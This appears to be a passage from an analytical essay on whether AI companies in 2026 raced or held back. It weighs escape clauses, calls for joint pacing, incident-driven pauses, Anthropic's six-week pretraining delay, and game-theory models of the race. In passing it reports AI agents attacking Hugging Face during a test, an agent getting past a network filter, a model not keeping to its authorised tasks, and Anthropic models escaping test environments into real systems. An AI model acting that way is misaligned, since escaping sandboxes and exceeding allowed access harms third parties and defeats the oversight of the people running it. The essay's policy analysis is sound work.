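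OpenAI published its clause in advance and Anthropic withdrew its pledge openly, so neither cheated in the way a company would by training a model in secret. But a pledge that a company can rewrite whenever it likes gives its rivals little assurance.

One would expect both clauses from a company that fears being the only one to hold back, but they would be just as useful to a company tempted to break ranks. Whatever the motive, they weaken restraint when competition is closest. At most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does, so no company with a policy like Anthropic's would have to pause. Under OpenAI's clause, one careless competitor could lead a more careful company to lower its standards.

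### Calls to slow down together

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei as replying, "I would prefer that," and warning that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Taken literally, Hassabis's answer describes a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma a party would race once the others had stopped. But he may have meant only that a pause by all would be better than a race by all, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. If both men were sincere, their answers are evidence against deadlock, in which the parties prefer a race by all to a pause by all, but they could give those answers without giving anything up.

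In June Anthropic published a report on AI systems that build their own successors. The company urged its rivals to help build a multilateral system of AI arms control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, objected that the company had offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, and called this "a pledge that never has to be kept".

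In July, senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the pressure not to slow down alone. It is somewhat better evidence of fear, because the signatories work at the competing labs and had less reason than a chief executive to flatter their companies. But they don't decide what their companies do, and employees who worry about the pace are more likely to sign.

Amodei's September essay went further because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking abilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments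 try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators that access.

Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Altman's reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI, and Hassabis also agreed publicly. OpenAI went further and promised to admit evaluators too.

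Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release didn't break a promise either, since Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But it shows that a company can support a slower pace and still release a new model.

### The governments' answers

President Trump rejected the call within two days. Axios reported in September that he considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs. Chinese state media also responded negatively to the plan.

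These reactions make the companies' statements harder to interpret. If a government refuses to impose rules on all companies, a company that wants to race can ask for binding rules without risking having to follow them. But a company that sincerely wants such rules also has more reason to fear slowing down alone.

Later that month the US government moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit what either may build. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is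 voluntary, courts can't enforce it, and a company could keep all three commitments without slowing its training.

### Pauses that followed an incident

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, each time after an incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a much wider pause in training and testing its most capable models in response. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

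OpenAI says the September pause had a "real competitive cost", which is plausible, although it hasn't published a figure. But its agents had just broken into another company's systems, so lawsuits, regulators and the chance of a worse accident were among its reasons to stop, regardless of what its rivals did. The pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back without such an incident. It does count against the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping, even briefly, while the others carry on.

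Anthropic has also paused work after incidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes how four Anthropic models escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. The company then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error.

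Anthropic had also held back a finished model, Mythos, from February to June because it thought the model too dangerous to release to the public. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by doing so. If he is right, no AI company gave up more through restraint that year. But Anthropic could still use Mythos internally, so it gave up sales and public standing more than technical progress.

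### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which he wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that the company "undertook it proactively". Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it behaves as people intend. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

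*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability leads. A company gives something up when it moves people, even if nobody is watching, so the moves may be better evidence of its intentions than the delay.

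Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The February policy no longer required a pause in so close a race, so Anthropic seems to have done more than it had to. But the delay did not stop all work. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that small-scale research continued inside the company, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the models already on sale were unaffected.

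The delay is also small compared with the speedup in AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with six idle weeks would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

### A waiting period for everyone

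Anthropic is also testing a smaller form of restraint. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The purpose is to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, with a possible extension by a regulator. This is one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and a power to block the training or use of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities.

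The difference between 14 days alone and 60 to 90 days for everyone fits either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In both games, a company can gain from a long wait if it binds all its rivals, but loses ground if it waits alone. Because a short wait risks little, it is weak evidence of a company's intentions. In Kydd's model of reassurance, even a hostile state will make a gesture if it is small enough.

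Critics doubt that Anthropic wants as strong a law as Amodei describes. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that the company had promoted in Congress leaked in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could go to court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei now says that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have asked for less in private because it thought Congress would pass no more. But a company that wants a strict rule for everyone should normally ask for the same rule in public and in private, so the difference is a reason for doubt.

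### What its rivals did

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the limits could rise over time, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

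The proposal includes no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcing body. But OpenAI complains that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and it has decided to publish its progress on perplexity even though this is commercially sensitive. OpenAI may be trying to reassure its rivals by giving them useful information. It could also be trying to make its preferred measure the industry standard.

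Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and not very reliable source, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind credited Gemini's progress to self-improvement the day before Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement.

The dates don't show that Google took advantage of its rivals' restraint. Developers take months to train and test a model, so Google had probably finished most of the work on these models before it could have known of Anthropic's delay. Google had also never promised to stop. Hassabis had said only that he favoured pacing and would probably support a pause if everyone took part. Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

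### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another thought that announcing the delay publicly would encourage employees to expose the claim if it were false. As of early December, nobody had publicly confirmed or disproved the delay.

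The best outside support for it is the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing. On 26 October the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft of its weights. Even Tech Trenches thinks Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the prospectus gives a commercial reason as well as a safety one. Protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's lead, so some of the delay may have been worthwhile for the company regardless of its effect on public safety.

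| Restraint in 2026 | What prompted it | What the company gave up | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Its own view of the danger | Sales and much of a public lead, by Amodei's account | That the model wasn't on general release |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks of that training | Very little |
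| OpenAI pauses more widely, September | An agent that got past a network filter | An unknown amount of progress | The shelved October release |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | Its own higher standard, by its account | At least six weeks of pretraining time | The prospectus and the essay |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Concern about AI building AI | Up to 14 days of a new model's help | Nothing so far |

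Embedded evaluators could narrow the last column, since they would be able to see when training started and what a new model worked on. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and is sympathetic to Amodei's aims, thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. If he is right, they are holding back for much the same reason that states resist arms inspectors. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes a passage Amodei wrote in September, which says that companies still choose "what to include and omit" in their own safety reports.

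### Publicity before and after a listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion. Eleven days later Amodei announced that the company would delay training its latest model, and the shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches argues that the company's warnings about danger repeatedly come around the time of product launches and fundraising, and that they serve as advertising for how powerful its models are.

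The share price is poor evidence for this. A major stock index was adding Anthropic that same day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. The essay also came too late to raise the offering price, and the delay had appeared among the risks to investors before the listing. Anthropic releases models so often that almost any essay it publishes will fall near a launch. Publicity may still have influenced when and how Amodei presented the delay. That wouldn't make the delay false, but it would make it less of a sacrifice, because a reputation for caution attracts customers and staff.

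Amodei openly relies on this effect, which he calls a "race to the top". If careful companies win customers and recruits, their competitors have a reason to copy them. He says this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

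### Temptation, fear or judgement

Temptation is the motive with the least direct evidence, since a company has little reason to admit to it. Anthropic's prospectus comes closest to an admission. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, summarises it as saying that Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI and will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own, apart from giving evaluators access. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a business professor, David Hsu, who says that the company is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that safety may fall behind. A company with shareholders certainly has something to gain from racing, but its warning about losing to rivals is a sign of fear as well as temptation, and a prospectus lists everything that could go wrong.

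Fear fits more of the record than temptation does. It would explain the escape clauses, the July statement, the answers at Davos and OpenAI's complaint that it can't see its rivals' standards. But nearly all of this evidence is what companies said or wrote, and a tempted company could have used the same words. The unilateral pauses don't settle the question either. They were short, and several followed accidents, so they show that the companies can tolerate a small disadvantage, not that they would give up a large gain.

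The clearest evidence for judgement is Amodei's statement that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. But he also wants a slower pace for everyone, so this isn't deadlock in every respect. Of the three options, he may rank joint pacing first, a race second and a joint halt third, which a table with only two choices can't represent.

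A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's post shows how the same belief can support both racing and a delay. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. With an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 percent. If a delay lowers Anthropic's chance of being first to 40 percent, the overall chance still improves if the delay makes its own system more than 85 percent likely to turn out well. A short delay could achieve that. An indefinite stop would let the rival get there first and leave the chance at 60 percent. The six-week delay is therefore compatible with a company trying to win because it trusts itself most.

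Amodei's statements in January and November are hard to reconcile unless the November one refers to a pause that excludes China. Mowshowitz has asked him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If the answer is yes, he is holding back because he fears the others won't keep to it, and better verification could help. If the answer is no, he would reject such a pause even with perfect verification.
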